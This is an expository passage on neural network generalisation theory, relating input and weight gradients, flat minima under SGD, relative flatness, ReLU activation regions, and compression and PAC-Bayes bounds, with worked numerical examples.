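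For example, let $x=(3,4)$ and let $W_1$ be the diagonal matrix with entries $1$ and $3$. Moving $x$ to $(3,4.5)$ changes the product $W_1x$ from $(3,12)$ to $(3,13.5)$. Keeping $x$ at $(3,4)$ and adding $0.18$ and $0.24$ to the second row of $W_1$ gives the same product. The input change has Euclidean norm $0.5$, and the weight change has norm $0.3$.

### The two gradients

For small changes, the identity becomes a relation between gradients. Let $g$ be the gradient of a single output $f$ with respect to the product $W_1x$. By the chain rule,

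$$\nabla_{W_1}f=g\,x^\top,\qquad \nabla_xf=W_1^\top g.$$

The Frobenius norm of $gx^\top$ is $\|g\|\,\|x\|$, and $W_1^\top$ stretches $g$ by at most $\|W_1\|$. Hence

$$\|\nabla_xf\|\le\frac{\|W_1\|}{\|x\|}\,\|\nabla_{W_1}f\|_F.$$

Ma and Ying (2021) used this inequality in *On Linear Stability of SGD and Input-Smoothness of Neural Networks* to connect flat minima with smooth functions.

In the example, suppose $g=(2,-1)$. The input gradient is $(2,-3)$, with length $3.61$. The weight gradient has rows $(6,8)$ and $(-3,-4)$ and Frobenius norm $11.18$, so the bound is $\tfrac35\times11.18=6.71$. The bound is loose because $W_1$ stretches the second coordinate most, while $g$ lies mainly along the first. If $g$ had the same length but pointed along the second coordinate, the length of the input gradient would equal the bound.

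The argument requires that each entry of $W_1$ can change independently. A convolutional layer applies the same weights at several positions, so it usually can't make the change $V$, and the inequality can fail. For example, if an image has two pixels and the first layer multiplies both by one shared weight $w=1$, let the output be the difference $wx_1-wx_2$. At $x=(1,1)$ the derivative with respect to $w$ is zero, but the input gradient is $(1,-1)$. Ma and Ying list convolutional networks among the models their analysis covers, but the analysis covers them only if we treat the weights at each position as separate parameters.

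A residual connection around the first layer causes a different problem because it lets part of the input bypass $W_1$. *A simple connection from loss flatness to compressed neural representations* (Chen, Recanatesi and Shea-Brown, 2023) handles this case with an extra term in the bound and also extends the inequality to networks with several outputs.

### Why the converse fails

A small first-layer weight gradient guarantees a small input gradient, provided that $\|W_1\|/\|x\|$ is moderate. The converse does not hold, and one reason is that $W_1^\top g$ can be small even when $g$ is large. For example, if two ReLU neurons have the same incoming weights $(1,1)$ and outgoing weights $1$ and $-1$, the output and the input gradient are zero for every input. At $x=(3,4)$, however, $g=(1,-1)$ and the first-layer weight gradient has norm $7.07$. Scaling both outgoing weights up by the same factor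 makes this norm arbitrarily large while the input gradient stays zero.

The later layers' weights and biases also have gradients. The derivative of an output with respect to its bias is always $1$, even if the network gives the same output for every input. The derivatives with respect to the last layer's weights are the activations of the last hidden layer, which can be large even where the output barely depends on the input.

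A single weight change may not be able to imitate separate shifts of several inputs. The change $V$ acts on another input $z$ as if $z$ had moved by $\delta$ times $x^\top z/\|x\|^2$, so an input perpendicular to $x$ does not move. Any change to $W_1$ acts linearly and so has twice the effect on $2x$ that it has on $x$. Therefore, if $W_1\delta$ is not zero, no change to $W_1$ can imitate moving $x$ by $\delta$ while leaving $2x$ in place. To imitate an arbitrary shift for each of $m$ inputs, one matrix $V$ would have to satisfy all $m$ equations $Vx_i=W_1\delta_i$. A solution is guaranteed only if the inputs are linearly independent, which is impossible when there are more examples than input coordinates. This is the case for FashionMNIST, a data set of clothing photographs, which has 60,000 training images of 784 pixels each.

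The gradient inequality avoids this difficulty because it holds for each example separately, and we can then square both sides and average over the training set.

### Flatness at an interpolating solution

The average that results is a standard measure of flatness. Take a network with one output and the squared loss

$$\hat R(\theta)=\frac1{2m}\sum_{i=1}^m\big(f(x_i;\theta)-y_i\big)^2.$$

Differentiating twice with respect to the weights gives the Hessian

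$$\nabla^2\hat R=\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^m\Big[\nabla_\theta f_i\,\nabla_\theta f_i^\top+(f_i-y_i)\,\nabla^2_\theta f_i\Big],$$

where $f_i$ is short for $f(x_i;\theta)$. At an interpolating solution $f_i=y_i$, so the second term vanishes. The trace of $\nabla_\theta f_i\nabla_\theta f_i^\top$ is the squared length of the gradient, and therefore

$$T:=\mathrm{tr}\,\nabla^2\hat R=\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^m\|\nabla_\theta f_i\|^2.$$

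The trace adds up the curvature of the training loss over all directions in weight space, so a small $T$ means a flat minimum. Because the first-layer weights are only some of the weights, the gradient inequality gives

$$\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^m\|\nabla_xf(x_i)\|^2\le\frac{\|W_1\|^2}{\min_i\|x_i\|^2}\,T.$$

The bound depends on the factor in front of $T$ as well as on $T$ itself. For the single neuron with $v=2$, $w=1$, $b=0.5$ and the training example $x=y=1$, the trace is $4+4+0.25=8.25$. The bound on the squared input gradient is also $8.25$, while the true value is $4$. The weights $v=1$, $w=2$, $b=1$ compute the same function and have a trace of only $3$, but $\|W_1\|^2$ is now $4$, so the bound rises to $12$. The flatter of two equivalent settings can therefore have the looser bound. Rescaling-invariant versions of the inequality remove this defect.

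Real training stops slightly short of interpolation. Chen and colleagues show that if every training error is below $\epsilon$ and the second derivatives of the output are at most $M$, the trace differs from the mean squared gradient by less than $pM\epsilon$, where $p$ is the number of weights. For large $p$, $\epsilon$ must be very small for this bound to be useful.

The identity requires the squared loss. Under the logistic loss, the loss's curvature with respect to the output approaches zero as predictions become confident. *Does Flatness imply Generalization for Logistic Loss in Univariate Two-Layer ReLU Network?* (2025) uses this to construct arbitrarily flat solutions that fit any labels, including noisy ones.

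### From SGD to test error

Ma and Ying combined the inequality with an explanation of why SGD finds flat minima. Let $a_i=\nabla_\theta f_i$ at an interpolating solution, and suppose the weights are slightly displaced from it. To first order, one SGD step with learning rate $\eta$ and batch size $B$ multiplies the displacement by $I-\eta A$, where $A$ is the average of $a_ia_i^\top$ over the batch. If such steps increase the displacement on average, SGD cannot settle at the solution.

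Miyagawa (2026), in *Symmetry-quotient Flatness and Generalization*, gives a short proof that stability limits the trace. It is written for weights with the rescaling symmetry removed, but works equally well for ordinary weights. Suppose that one step does not increase the expected squared length of any displacement. Summing this condition over all directions gives

$$\eta\,\mathbb E\,\mathrm{tr}(A^2)\le2\,\mathbb E\,\mathrm{tr}(A)=2T.$$

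The trace of $A^2$ is at least the sum of $\|a_i\|^4/B^2$ over the batch. Its expected value is therefore at least the mean of $\|a_i\|^4$ divided by $B$, which in turn is at least $T^2/B$. Combining the two inequalities gives

$$T\le\frac{2B}{\eta}.$$

For a learning rate of $0.1$ and batches of 20, $T$ can be at most $400$. Halving the batch size or doubling the learning rate halves the limit.

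Ma and Ying's own theorem also covers higher moments. If SGD is stable in a sense that involves the $k$-th moments of the displacement, the average of the $2k$-th powers of the gradients satisfies

$$\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^ma_{ij}^{2k}\le\frac{2^kB^{k-1}}{\eta^k}$$

for every weight $j$. With a larger $k$, no single example can have a gradient far above the others.

So far the chain controls input gradients only at the training inputs, and a function can be flat there and steep everywhere else. To extend this control to nearby inputs, Ma and Ying use the exact form of the identity. The network's output at an input $x$ near $x_i$ equals the output at $x_i$ of a network with a slightly different first layer. If the weight gradients at $x_i$ remain moderate for all weights within distance $s$ of the solution, then the input gradients remain moderate for all inputs within $s\|x_i\|/\|W_1\|$ of $x_i$.

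Finally, to bound the test error, Ma and Ying assume that, with high probability over the choice of training set, all but a small share $\tau$ of test inputs lie within distance $r$ of some training input. If both the network and the correct function $f^*$ are bounded by $M$, the expected squared error is then at most of order $m^{1/k}r^2+\tau M^2$.

Miyagawa proves a version that needs only the trace. It assumes that the network is affine within $r$ of each training input, as a ReLU network is when the activation pattern does not change there. It also assigns each covered test input to one nearby training input, such that no training input accounts for more than a share $\nu/m$ of the data distribution. If $f^*$ has Lipschitz constant $L$, then for a test input $x$ assigned to $x_i$,

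$$f(x)-f^*(x)=\nabla_xf(x_i)^\top(x-x_i)+f^*(x_i)-f^*(x),$$

and the square of this is at most $2r^2(\|\nabla_xf(x_i)\|^2+L^2)$. Averaging over the data gives, for ordinary weights,

$$\mathbb E\big(f(x)-f^*(x)\big)^2\le2\nu r^2\left(\frac{\|W_1\|^2}{\min_i\|x_i\|^2}\,T+L^2\right)+4M^2\tau.$$

This is the same argument as the one from close neighbours, except that the smoothness of $f$ now follows from flatness instead of being assumed. The number of examples needed to meet the covering condition still grows exponentially with the dimension of the data, so Ma and Ying recommend their bound for data near low-dimensional surfaces.

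The required distance $r$ can be tiny. If $\|W_1\|=2.27$, inputs have length $5$, and $T$ is at its limit of $400$, the bound on the mean squared input gradient is $82$. With $\nu=1$, the part of the error bound that comes from this gradient falls below $0.01$ only if $r$ is at most $0.008$, so test images would have to match training images to within about 0.16% of their length. A trained network may be much flatter than stability requires, and then a larger $r$ is enough.

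In one of Miyagawa's experiments, all 28 networks that interpolated the training data satisfied the bound. But Miyagawa used four-dimensional inputs and drew the test inputs from balls of radius $0.15$ around the 25 training inputs. The covering condition therefore held by construction, so the experiment gives no evidence that it holds for real images.

### Gradients measured after training

To check the link between the two gradients, Ma and Ying trained a fully connected network with three hidden layers of 500 neurons on 5,000 FashionMNIST images from five classes, and a small convolutional network on 2,000 CIFAR-10 images from two classes. They varied the learning rate with the batch size fixed at 20, and the batch size with the learning rate fixed at $0.1$. They did five runs of 100,000 SGD steps for each setting. For each trained network, they computed the root mean square of the weight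 gradient and of the input gradient over the training set.

In scatter plots for both data sets, the two quantities rose and fell together. Large learning rates and small batches tended to give low values of both, as the stability argument predicts. A residual network trained on ten classes of CIFAR-100 showed a similar pattern. These experiments support the links from SGD to flatness and from flatness to input smoothness, but they do not examine the final link, from input smoothness to test error.

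The inequality is useful only if $\|W_1\|$ stays moderate. In the FashionMNIST runs, its average grew as follows.

| SGD steps | 0 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 20,000 | 50,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\lVert W_1\rVert$ | 1.032 | 1.034 | 1.218 | 2.011 | 2.257 | 2.270 |

The squared norm in the bound grew by a factor of $4.8$, and almost all of that growth happened in the first 20,000 steps. Ma and Ying attribute the levelling off to a property of ReLU networks. When the learning rate is very small, training nearly preserves the difference between certain products of neighbouring weight matrices, so one layer cannot grow alone.

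Chen and colleagues object that the inequality does not by itself explain the correlation. An upper bound on the input gradient can rise while the input gradient falls, and the factor $\|W_1\|^2/\min_i\|x_i\|^2$ differs between networks. They trained 100 networks for each of several combinations of architecture and data set, varying the learning rate, batch size and initialisation. Input sensitivity correlated positively with sharpness in every combination, but its correlation with the full first-layer bound, including the factor in front, was negative in some cases.

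Their remedy is to apply the inequality at every layer. Let $x_i^{\ell}$ be the vector that enters layer $\ell$ for example $i$, and $W_\ell$ that layer's weight matrix. Adding up the sensitivities of the output to all these vectors gives

$$\frac1m\sum_{i,\ell}\|\nabla_{x^{\ell}}f(x_i)\|\le\sqrt{\frac1m\sum_{i,\ell}\frac{\|W_\ell\|^2}{\|x_i^{\ell}\|^2}}\;\sqrt T.$$

The two sides of this bound were positively correlated in every setting tested. Across 181 pretrained vision transformers, sharpness and input sensitivity were also related, but only after normalising both for scale, and two model families did not follow the trend.

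### Relative flatness

Petzka, Kamp and colleagues (2021), in *Relative Flatness and Generalization*, apply the identity to a hidden layer and build a theory of generalisation on it. Write the network as $\psi(W\phi(x))$, where $\phi(x)$ is the vector of $h$ features that the lower layers compute, $W$ holds the weights of the chosen layer, and $\psi$ is the rest of the network. For any $h\times h$ matrix $A$,

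$$W\big(\phi(x)+A\phi(x)\big)=(W+WA)\,\phi(x).$$

A single weight change $WA$ reproduces the perturbations of every example because the same matrix $A$ generates them all. The earlier formula for one input is the case $\phi(x)=x$ and $A=\delta x^\top/\|x\|^2$.

To connect this with the generalisation gap, surround the feature vector of each training example with a small cloud of perturbed vectors, whose radius is a fraction $\delta$ of the vector's length (here $\delta$ is a number). Let $R_{\text{cloud}}$ be the average loss over all the clouds, with the correct label at each perturbed point. Then

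$$R-\hat R=\underbrace{(R-R_{\text{cloud}})}_{\text{representativeness}}+\underbrace{(R_{\text{cloud}}-\hat R)}_{\text{feature robustness}}.$$

Representativeness measures how well the clouds approximate the true distribution of features. Feature robustness measures how much the loss rises when the features of the training examples move. If the clouds shrink to points, feature robustness becomes zero and representativeness equals the whole gap. Wider clouds may approximate the distribution better, but the loss inside them may be higher.

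Now assume that the correct label is constant within each cloud. By the identity, feature robustness is then the rise in training loss when $W$ changes to $W+WA$, averaged over random matrices $A$. For $A$ equal to $\delta$ times a random orthogonal matrix, a second-order expansion around a local minimum gives an average rise of

$$\frac{\delta^2}{2h}\,\kappa+O(\delta^3),\qquad \kappa=\sum_{s,t}\langle w_s,w_t\rangle\,\mathrm{tr}\,H_{st}.$$

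Here $w_s$ is row $s$ of $W$, and $H_{st}$ contains the second derivatives of the training loss with respect to the weights in rows $s$ and $t$. Petzka and colleagues call $\kappa$ relative flatness, although a larger value means a sharper minimum. If $W$ has a single row $w$, the formula reduces to $\kappa=\|w\|^2\,\mathrm{tr}\,H$. The random matrix moves $w$ by $\delta\|w\|$ in a random direction, and the average curvature over all directions is $\mathrm{tr}\,H/h$.

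For an interpolating solution with the squared loss, we can compute $\kappa$ exactly. Let $g_i$ be the gradient of the output with respect to $W\phi(x_i)$. The trace of $H_{st}$ is the average of $g_{i,s}\,g_{i,t}\,\|\phi(x_i)\|^2$, and summing over the rows gives

$$\kappa=\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^m\|\phi(x_i)\|^2\,\|W^\top g_i\|^2.$$

Since $W^\top g_i$ is the gradient of the output with respect to the features, $\kappa$ is the mean squared feature gradient, weighted by the squared length of the feature vector. With $x=(3,4)$, $g=(2,-1)$ and the diagonal $W_1$, $\kappa$ is $25\times13=325$. Ma and Ying's inequality becomes an equality here. If the chosen layer is the first, relative flatness is a form of input sensitivity and has the same value for all weight settings that compute the same function.

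For the last layer of a classifier trained with cross-entropy, by contrast, *When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function* gives one example's contribution to relative flatness as $\|\phi\|^2\,\mathrm{tr}(W^\top PW)$, where $P=\mathrm{diag}(p)-pp^\top$ and $p$ is the vector of predicted probabilities. $P$ approaches zero as the prediction becomes certain. As long as no two classes tie for the highest score, multiplying the last layer by a large number therefore drives relative flatness towards zero without changing any predicted label.

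### When flat features help

The assumption of locally constant labels is reasonable for photographs, because a slightly altered picture of a cat still shows a cat. It usually fails for regression. If the correct output is $y(x)=x$, the function $f(x)=x$ has no error anywhere, while a flatter function that fits the same training point is wrong on both sides of that point. Petzka and colleagues show that the change in the correct label can affect the loss more strongly than flatness does.

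They tested the assumption on synthetic features drawn from four Gaussian clusters, two for each class. For each distance between the clusters, they generated 100 data sets of 500 examples and trained a linear classifier on each. When the clusters were far apart, so that labels rarely changed between neighbouring points, relative flatness correlated with the generalisation gap. As the clusters moved closer together, the correlation weakened and eventually disappeared.

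Flatness also leaves the representativeness term untouched. *Flatness is Necessary, Neural Collapse is Not* (2025) points out that a flat network does not generalise if its training features are unrepresentative of new data. For a general guarantee, Petzka and colleagues bound representativeness with results on density estimation. With probability at least $1-\Delta$, the gap is at most about

$$m^{-2/(4+h)}\left(\frac{\kappa}{2h}+C_1+\frac{C_2}{\sqrt\Delta}\right),$$

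where $C_1$ and $C_2$ depend on the distribution of the features and the largest possible loss. The exponent contains the number of features instead of the number of pixels, but this is seldom small enough. For 84 features, the size of the last hidden layer of the classic network LeNet5, the factor in front is $0.78$ at 50,000 examples. Halving it would take $2^{44}$ times as many. Petzka and colleagues expect representativeness to be much better in practice than this worst case. On synthetic data, an estimate of it from random splits of the training set, combined with relative flatness, came close to the true gap, although the result was no longer a guaranteed bound.

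Their main experiment used LeNet5 on CIFAR-10. They varied the initialisation, learning rate, batch size and optimiser to obtain 110 different minima, and computed relative flatness for the last hidden layer's features. Its correlation with the generalisation gap was stronger than that of the trace of the Hessian, the Euclidean norm of the weights, a PAC-Bayes measure of flatness or the Fisher–Rao norm (which rescaling also leaves unchanged). The correlation was somewhat weaker but still high when they used a different fully connected layer. *An accurate flatness measure to estimate the generalization performance of CNN models* (2026) extends the measure and the two-part split to convolutional layers.

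The choice of layer affects what relative flatness measures. Chen and colleagues found no significant correlation between relative flatness and the sensitivity of the output to the input. This result is compatible with the exact formula for $\kappa$, which at a hidden layer contains the gradient with respect to that layer's features. The lower layers may amplify or shrink an input perturbation before it reaches those features, and $\kappa$ does not measure this change.

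## How are the two sensitivities related in a ReLU network?

In a ReLU network, both sensitivities come from the same product of matrices. Which matrices appear in it depends on the activation pattern, the record of which neurons are on and which are off for a given input and given weights. Let $D_\ell$ be the diagonal matrix with a $1$ for every neuron of hidden layer $\ell$ that is on and a $0$ for every neuron that is off. Multiplying by $D_\ell$ has the same effect as applying the ReLU, so a network with weight matrices $W_1,\dots,W_L$ and no biases computes

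$$f(x;\theta)=W_L\,D_{L-1}W_{L-1}\cdots D_1W_1\,x.$$

For example, let $W_1$ be the diagonal matrix with entries $1$ and $3$, and let $W_2=(2,-1)$. At $x=(3,-4)$, $W_1x$ is $(3,-12)$, so only the first neuron is on. $D_1$ therefore has diagonal entries $1$ and $0$, and the output is $6$.

While the activation pattern stays the same, the matrices $D_\ell$ are constant, so the output is linear in $x$ (affine if the network has biases). The inputs that share a pattern form a linear region. The output is also affine in the weights of any one layer when the other layers are fixed, but it is a polynomial of degree $L$ in all the weights together, because each term is a product of one weight from each layer along a path from input to output.

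This is why the derivatives predicted an output of $1.45$ instead of the true $1.47$ when all three weights of the neuron $v\cdot\mathrm{ReLU}(wx-b)$ changed by $0.1$. The missing $0.02$ is the change in $v$ ($0.1$) times the change in $wx-b$ ($0.2$).

For a network with one output, splitting the product at layer $\ell$ extends the earlier formula for the first layer's weight gradient to every layer:

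$$f=g_\ell^\top W_\ell\,h_{\ell-1},\qquad \nabla_{W_\ell}f=g_\ell\,h_{\ell-1}^\top.$$

Here $h_{\ell-1}$ is the vector that enters layer $\ell$ (with $h_0=x$), and $g_\ell$ is the gradient of the output with respect to $W_\ell h_{\ell-1}$. The weight gradient has Frobenius norm $\|g_\ell\|\,\|h_{\ell-1}\|$, so it is large if the incoming signal is large or if the later layers respond strongly. A weight change $U_\ell$ adds $U_\ell h_{\ell-1}$ to the signal. In this sense, as Labatie points out, noise on the weights is equivalent to noise on the signal.

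### Moving the input or moving the boundary

With $v=2$, $w=1$ and $b=0.5$, the same neuron has its kink, the point where it switches on, at $x=b/w=0.5$. At $x=1$ the pre-activation, the number to which the neuron applies the ReLU, is $0.5$. Lowering $x$ to $0.4$ moves the input below the kink, which makes the pre-activation $-0.1$ and switches the neuron off. Lowering $w$ to $0.4$ while $x$ stays at $1$ also makes the pre-activation $-0.1$, but by moving the kink to $1.25$, above the input.

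Because all examples share the same weights, lowering $w$ also reduces the output at $x=2$ from $3$ to $0.6$ and the output at $x=3$ from $5$ to $1.4$.

Weight space is also divided into regions. For the training inputs $1$, $2$ and $3$, the neuron switches where $b=w$, $b=2w$ and $b=3w$. These three lines divide the $(w,b)$ plane into six sectors, and in each sector the neuron is on for a different subset of the inputs. In one sector it is on only at $x=3$, so the other two examples do not affect its gradient.

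In a larger network, each hidden neuron has its own boundary in input space. The boundaries of first-layer neurons are flat, and those of deeper neurons bend where they cross the boundary of an earlier neuron. In weight space, each pair of a hidden neuron and a training input has its own boundary, so a network with 400 hidden neurons and 60,000 training inputs has 24 million boundaries there.

Suppose a first-layer neuron has incoming weights $w_j$ and pre-activation $z$ on input $x$. The shortest input change that reaches the neuron's boundary has length $|z|/\|w_j\|$, and the shortest change to $w_j$ that does so has length $|z|/\|x\|$. A pre-activation near zero therefore puts the network close to a boundary in both input space and parameter space, unless $\|w_j\|$ or $\|x\|$ is very small.

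### A large output requires both sensitivities

Multiplying the input of a bias-free ReLU network by a positive number multiplies the output by the same number and leaves the activation pattern unchanged. The output therefore equals the input Jacobian times the input. Arora, Ge and colleagues (2018), in *Stronger generalization bounds for deep nets via a compression approach*, use this identity for any block of consecutive layers. The weights of each layer satisfy a similar identity, which follows from $f=g_\ell^\top W_\ell h_{\ell-1}$. For a single output,

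$$f=x\cdot\nabla_xf=\langle W_\ell,\nabla_{W_\ell}f\rangle\quad\text{for every layer }\ell,$$

where the angle brackets mean multiplying matching entries and adding up the results.

With the matrices above and $x=(3,4)$, both neurons are on and the output is $2\cdot3-12=-6$. As in the earlier example with the same numbers, the gradient with respect to the input is $(2,-3)$, and the gradient with respect to $W_1$ has rows $(6,8)$ and $(-3,-4)$. Their inner products with $x$ and $W_1$, respectively, are both $6-12=-6$. The gradient with respect to the last layer's weights $(2,-1)$ is the hidden vector $(3,12)$, and the inner product of the two is also $-6$.

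An inner product cannot exceed the product of the lengths, and the weight gradient is the product of a column and a row. Hence

$$\|\nabla_xf\|\ge\frac{|f|}{\|x\|},\qquad \|\nabla_{W_\ell}f\|_F\ge\frac{|f|}{\|W_\ell\|}.$$

In the example, these minimum values are $1.2$ for the input and $2$ for the first layer, while the true norms are $3.61$ and $11.18$. A bias-free network that produces a large output from an input and weights of moderate norm cannot have low sensitivity to either the input or the weights.

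The same holds for the difference between two class scores. If the correct class leads by a margin $M$, the gradient of that lead with respect to the input has length at least $M/\|x\|$. Training with cross-entropy tends to keep raising the scores, which also raises the minimum sensitivity. We therefore learn little about a classifier from its gradient norm unless we compare that norm with the margin, as the bounds of Sokolić and colleagues and of Neyshabur and colleagues do.

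The identity also limits how flat an interpolating solution can be. With the squared loss and labels of $\pm1$, the trace $T$ of the Hessian is the mean squared length of the weight gradients, so

$$T\ge\sum_{\ell=1}^L\frac1{\|W_\ell\|^2}.$$

Ten layers of spectral norm $1$ give a trace of at least $10$, whatever the data.

Adding the identities for all layers gives $\langle\theta,\nabla_\theta f\rangle=Lf$, so increasing every weight by 1% increases the output by about $L$%. For the chain of ten weights of $2$, whose output is $1{,}024$, the predicted increase is $102$ and the actual increase is $107$.

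Biases weaken the result for inputs. Scaling the input and all the biases together still scales the output, so the identity becomes

$$f=x\cdot\nabla_xf+\sum_\ell b_\ell\cdot\nabla_{b_\ell}f.$$

At $x=1$, the neuron's input term is $2$ and its bias term is $-1$, so its output is $1$. A network that outputs the same large number for every input has no input sensitivity, so its entire output comes from the bias terms.

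### What happens at a boundary

The output changes continuously when a neuron switches on or off, but the gradients jump. With $x=1$, $v=2$ and $b=0.5$, the neuron switches at $w=0.5$. Just below this value, every derivative is zero. Just above it, the derivative of the output is $2$ with respect to $w$ and about $1$ with respect to $x$. Between $w=0.499$ and $w=0.501$, the output changes by only $0.002$, but if the correct label is $1$, the derivative of the squared loss with respect to $w$ goes from $0$ to $-3.992$. This is a change of about 2,000 per unit of weight, and the rate grows without limit as the two weights approach the boundary.

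*Why Smooth Stability Assumptions Fail for ReLU Learning* (Katende, 2025) uses a similar one-neuron example to show that the gradient of the loss has no finite Lipschitz constant over all weights, although many analyses of training stability assume one. Replacing ReLU with a smooth approximation does not help, because the constant goes to infinity as the approximation improves. For instance, $\frac1\beta\log(1+e^{\beta z})$ approaches ReLU as $\beta$ grows, but its second derivative at zero is $\beta/4$.

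A global smoothness constant can fail to exist even without ReLU. A two-layer network with no activation function computes $vwx$, and its squared loss has unbounded second derivatives if $v$ and $w$ can be arbitrarily large. Restricting the weights to a bounded set fixes this for the linear network but not for a ReLU network, because the set may contain a boundary between regions. The loss can still be smooth within one region, so Katende recommends stability conditions that apply only to the part of weight space that training visits.

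The jump in the loss gradient is proportional to the slope of the loss at the current output. With a squared loss, the jump is therefore zero when the network fits the example exactly, which is why the one-neuron proof must exclude a label of zero. At an interpolating solution, only the second derivatives jump. Hessian-based measures of flatness are then still meaningful inside a region, but they can differ between the two sides of a boundary.

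The jumps do not affect bounds on finite changes. ReLU never increases the distance between two numbers, so the perturbation lemma holds however many neurons switch. Suppose noise changes a neuron's pre-activation by $e$. The neuron can switch only if $|e|$ is at least as large as the pre-activation's distance from zero, and its output then differs from the linear prediction by at most $|e|$. For example, when $w$ falls from $1$ to $0.4$, the linear prediction for the ReLU's output is $-0.1$ and the true value is $0$.

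This continuity matters for robustness to weight changes. Li and Saad (2019), in *Large Deviation Analysis of Function Sensitivity in Random Deep Neural Networks*, compare ReLU with the sign function, which jumps from $-1$ to $1$ at zero. Suppose each neuron's incoming weight vector rotates by a small angle $\vartheta$ in a random direction. For very wide networks with random weights, their formulas imply that the first layer's activations change by about $\vartheta$ relative to their size with ReLU, but by $\sqrt{4\vartheta/\pi}$ with the sign function. At $\vartheta=0.01$, these changes are 1% and 11%. After three layers with rotated weights, they are 1.7% with ReLU and 70% with the sign function.

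### How close are the boundaries?

In *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks* (2019), Boris Hanin and David Rolnick proved that the average number of linear regions along a line in a randomly initialised network grows only in proportion to the number of neurons. The average distance from an input to the nearest region boundary scales like the inverse of the number of neurons. Specially constructed networks can have a number of regions that grows exponentially with depth, but Hanin and Rolnick's experiments suggested that the number stays far below this exponential maximum after training.

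Boundaries are still close together in a network with many thousands of neurons. A perturbation of practical size will usually cross many of them, although each crossing adds or removes just one neuron's contribution.

The nearest boundary is likely to be much closer in weight space than in input space, because every training input adds more boundaries. As a rough illustration, suppose that the 24 million pre-activations of 400 neurons on 60,000 inputs were independent standard Gaussians. The smallest magnitude would typically be about $5\times10^{-8}$. A proof that requires every neuron to stay active or inactive, as it was before the noise, on every training input would then hold only for tiny amounts of noise in the weights.

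### Compressing a network that resists noise

The perturbation lemma bounds $\|h_{i-1}\|$ and $\|g_i\|$ by products of spectral norms. On real inputs, both quantities can be far smaller than these bounds, because the directions of greatest stretch in successive layers seldom align. We can measure both quantities on the training data, but a generalisation bound also requires controlling them on new data.

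Arora and colleagues avoid this problem by bounding the error of a compressed network. They first tested how noise travels through VGG-19, a 19-layer image classifier, trained on CIFAR-10. They added Gaussian noise to one layer's input, scaled to 10% of the input's length, and measured the relative error in all later layers. The error shrank rapidly as it passed through these layers.

A trained layer can shrink noise relative to the signal because the signal lies along directions that the layer stretches, whereas noise spreads over all directions. The "layer cushion" $\mu_i$ measures this for the worst training input:

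$$\mu_i=\min_x\frac{\|W_ih_{i-1}\|}{\|W_i\|_F\,\|h_{i-1}\|}.$$

For a random matrix with 1,000 inputs, the ratio is about $0.03$. A larger value means that the layer amplifies the signal more than it amplifies random noise. The "interlayer cushion" $\mu_{i\to}$ is the smallest such ratio for the Jacobians from layer $i$ to later layers. The Jacobian times the signal in layer $i$ equals the signal in the later layer, by the homogeneity identity.

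To compress a layer, draw $k$ matrices with random entries of $\pm1$ before seeing the data. Store only the inner products $\langle W_i,M_1\rangle,\dots,\langle W_i,M_k\rangle$, and replace $W_i$ with the average of the matrices $\langle W_i,M_j\rangle M_j$. The resulting error behaves much like Gaussian noise, which the later layers shrink. Large cushions therefore allow a small $k$. Counting the stored numbers gives a bound for the compressed network: with high probability, its error rate is at most

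$$\hat R_\gamma+\tilde O\left(\sqrt{\frac{c^2L^2\max_x\|f(x)\|^2}{\gamma^2m}\sum_{i=1}^L\frac1{\mu_i^2\mu_{i\to}^2}}\right),$$

where $\hat R_\gamma$ is the original network's share of training examples with margin at most $\gamma$, $\tilde O$ hides logarithmic factors, and $c$ limits how much the ReLUs shrink a layer's vector. The cushions and the size of the actual output have replaced the product of spectral norms.

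This proof allows neurons to switch, but the resulting departure from linear behaviour must be small relative to the noise, and this requirement becomes stricter with depth. The departures measured in the trained VGG-19 were small.

For convolutional networks, the sum contains further factors. The table gives its terms, which serve as effective numbers of parameters, for seven layers of VGG-19.

| Layer | Actual weights | Effective parameters | Ratio |
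|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,728 | 1,645 | 95% |
| 4 | 147,456 | 644,654 | 437% |
| 6 | 589,824 | 3,457,882 | 586% |
| 9 | 1,179,648 | 36,921 | 3.1% |
| 12 | 2,359,296 | 22,735 | 1.0% |
| 15 | 2,359,296 | 26,584 | 1.1% |
| 18 | 262,144 | 5,052 | 1.9% |

Most of the network's weights are in the later layers, where the method reduces the count to a few per cent or less. In layers 4 and 6, however, counting the actual weights would give a smaller number. The seven terms add up to about 4.2 million. On the same network, the best earlier norm-based bound, from Bartlett and colleagues, gave about $10^{15}$. Both figures omit depth, logarithms and constants, and the 4.2 million also omits the ratio of output size to margin. The improvement is large, but 4.2 million is still far more than the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10, so the bound does not guarantee a useful error rate.

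The cushions depend on what the network has learned. Arora and colleagues trained the smaller network AlexNet on CIFAR-10 with true labels and with shuffled ones. Both versions fitted the training data perfectly, but validation accuracy was 77% with true labels and 10% with shuffled ones. The version with true labels had larger cushions. During the training of VGG-19, the bound and the test error both kept falling after the training error had almost reached zero.

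### Keeping every neuron on its side

In *Deterministic PAC-Bayesian generalization bounds for deep networks via generalizing noise-resilience*, Nagarajan and Kolter (2019) obtained a bound for the original network. The bound requires that, on the training data, hidden vectors are short, Jacobians between layers are small, and pre-activations stay away from zero. The last condition ensures that small noise in the weights does not switch any neuron on or off, so the noise propagates linearly through the network.

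Their proof transfers these conditions from training data to new data one at a time, starting from the lowest layer. Each step works like the margin argument of Neyshabur and colleagues, with a pre-activation in place of the margin. Once the proof shows that a layer's pre-activations stay away from zero on most new inputs, it can use this to transfer the next layer's condition. It needs a noise bound only for each input separately, whereas Neyshabur and colleagues needed one that holds for all inputs at once, which brought in the spectral norms.

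The resulting bound on the gap has the form

$$\tilde O\left(L\sqrt{\frac{\|\theta-\theta_0\|^2}{\sigma^2m}}\right),$$

where $\theta_0$ is the initialisation and $\sigma$ is the largest noise level that preserves all the conditions. One limit on $1/\sigma$ comes from the output. It contains the sum of $\|h_{i-1}\|$ times the norm of the Jacobian from layer $i$ to the output, divided by the margin, with each norm replaced by its maximum over the training data. Another limit is inversely proportional to the smallest pre-activation.

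On MNIST networks of width 40, the limits that do not involve pre-activations were mostly between $1$ and $100$ and grew with depth $L$ like $1.57^L$. The corresponding term with the product of spectral norms reached $10^3$ to $10^5$ and grew like $2.15^L$. But for shallow networks, the smallest pre-activation made the complete bound orders of magnitude larger than the earlier bounds. In a separate experiment, the complete bound became the smallest only at a depth of 28.

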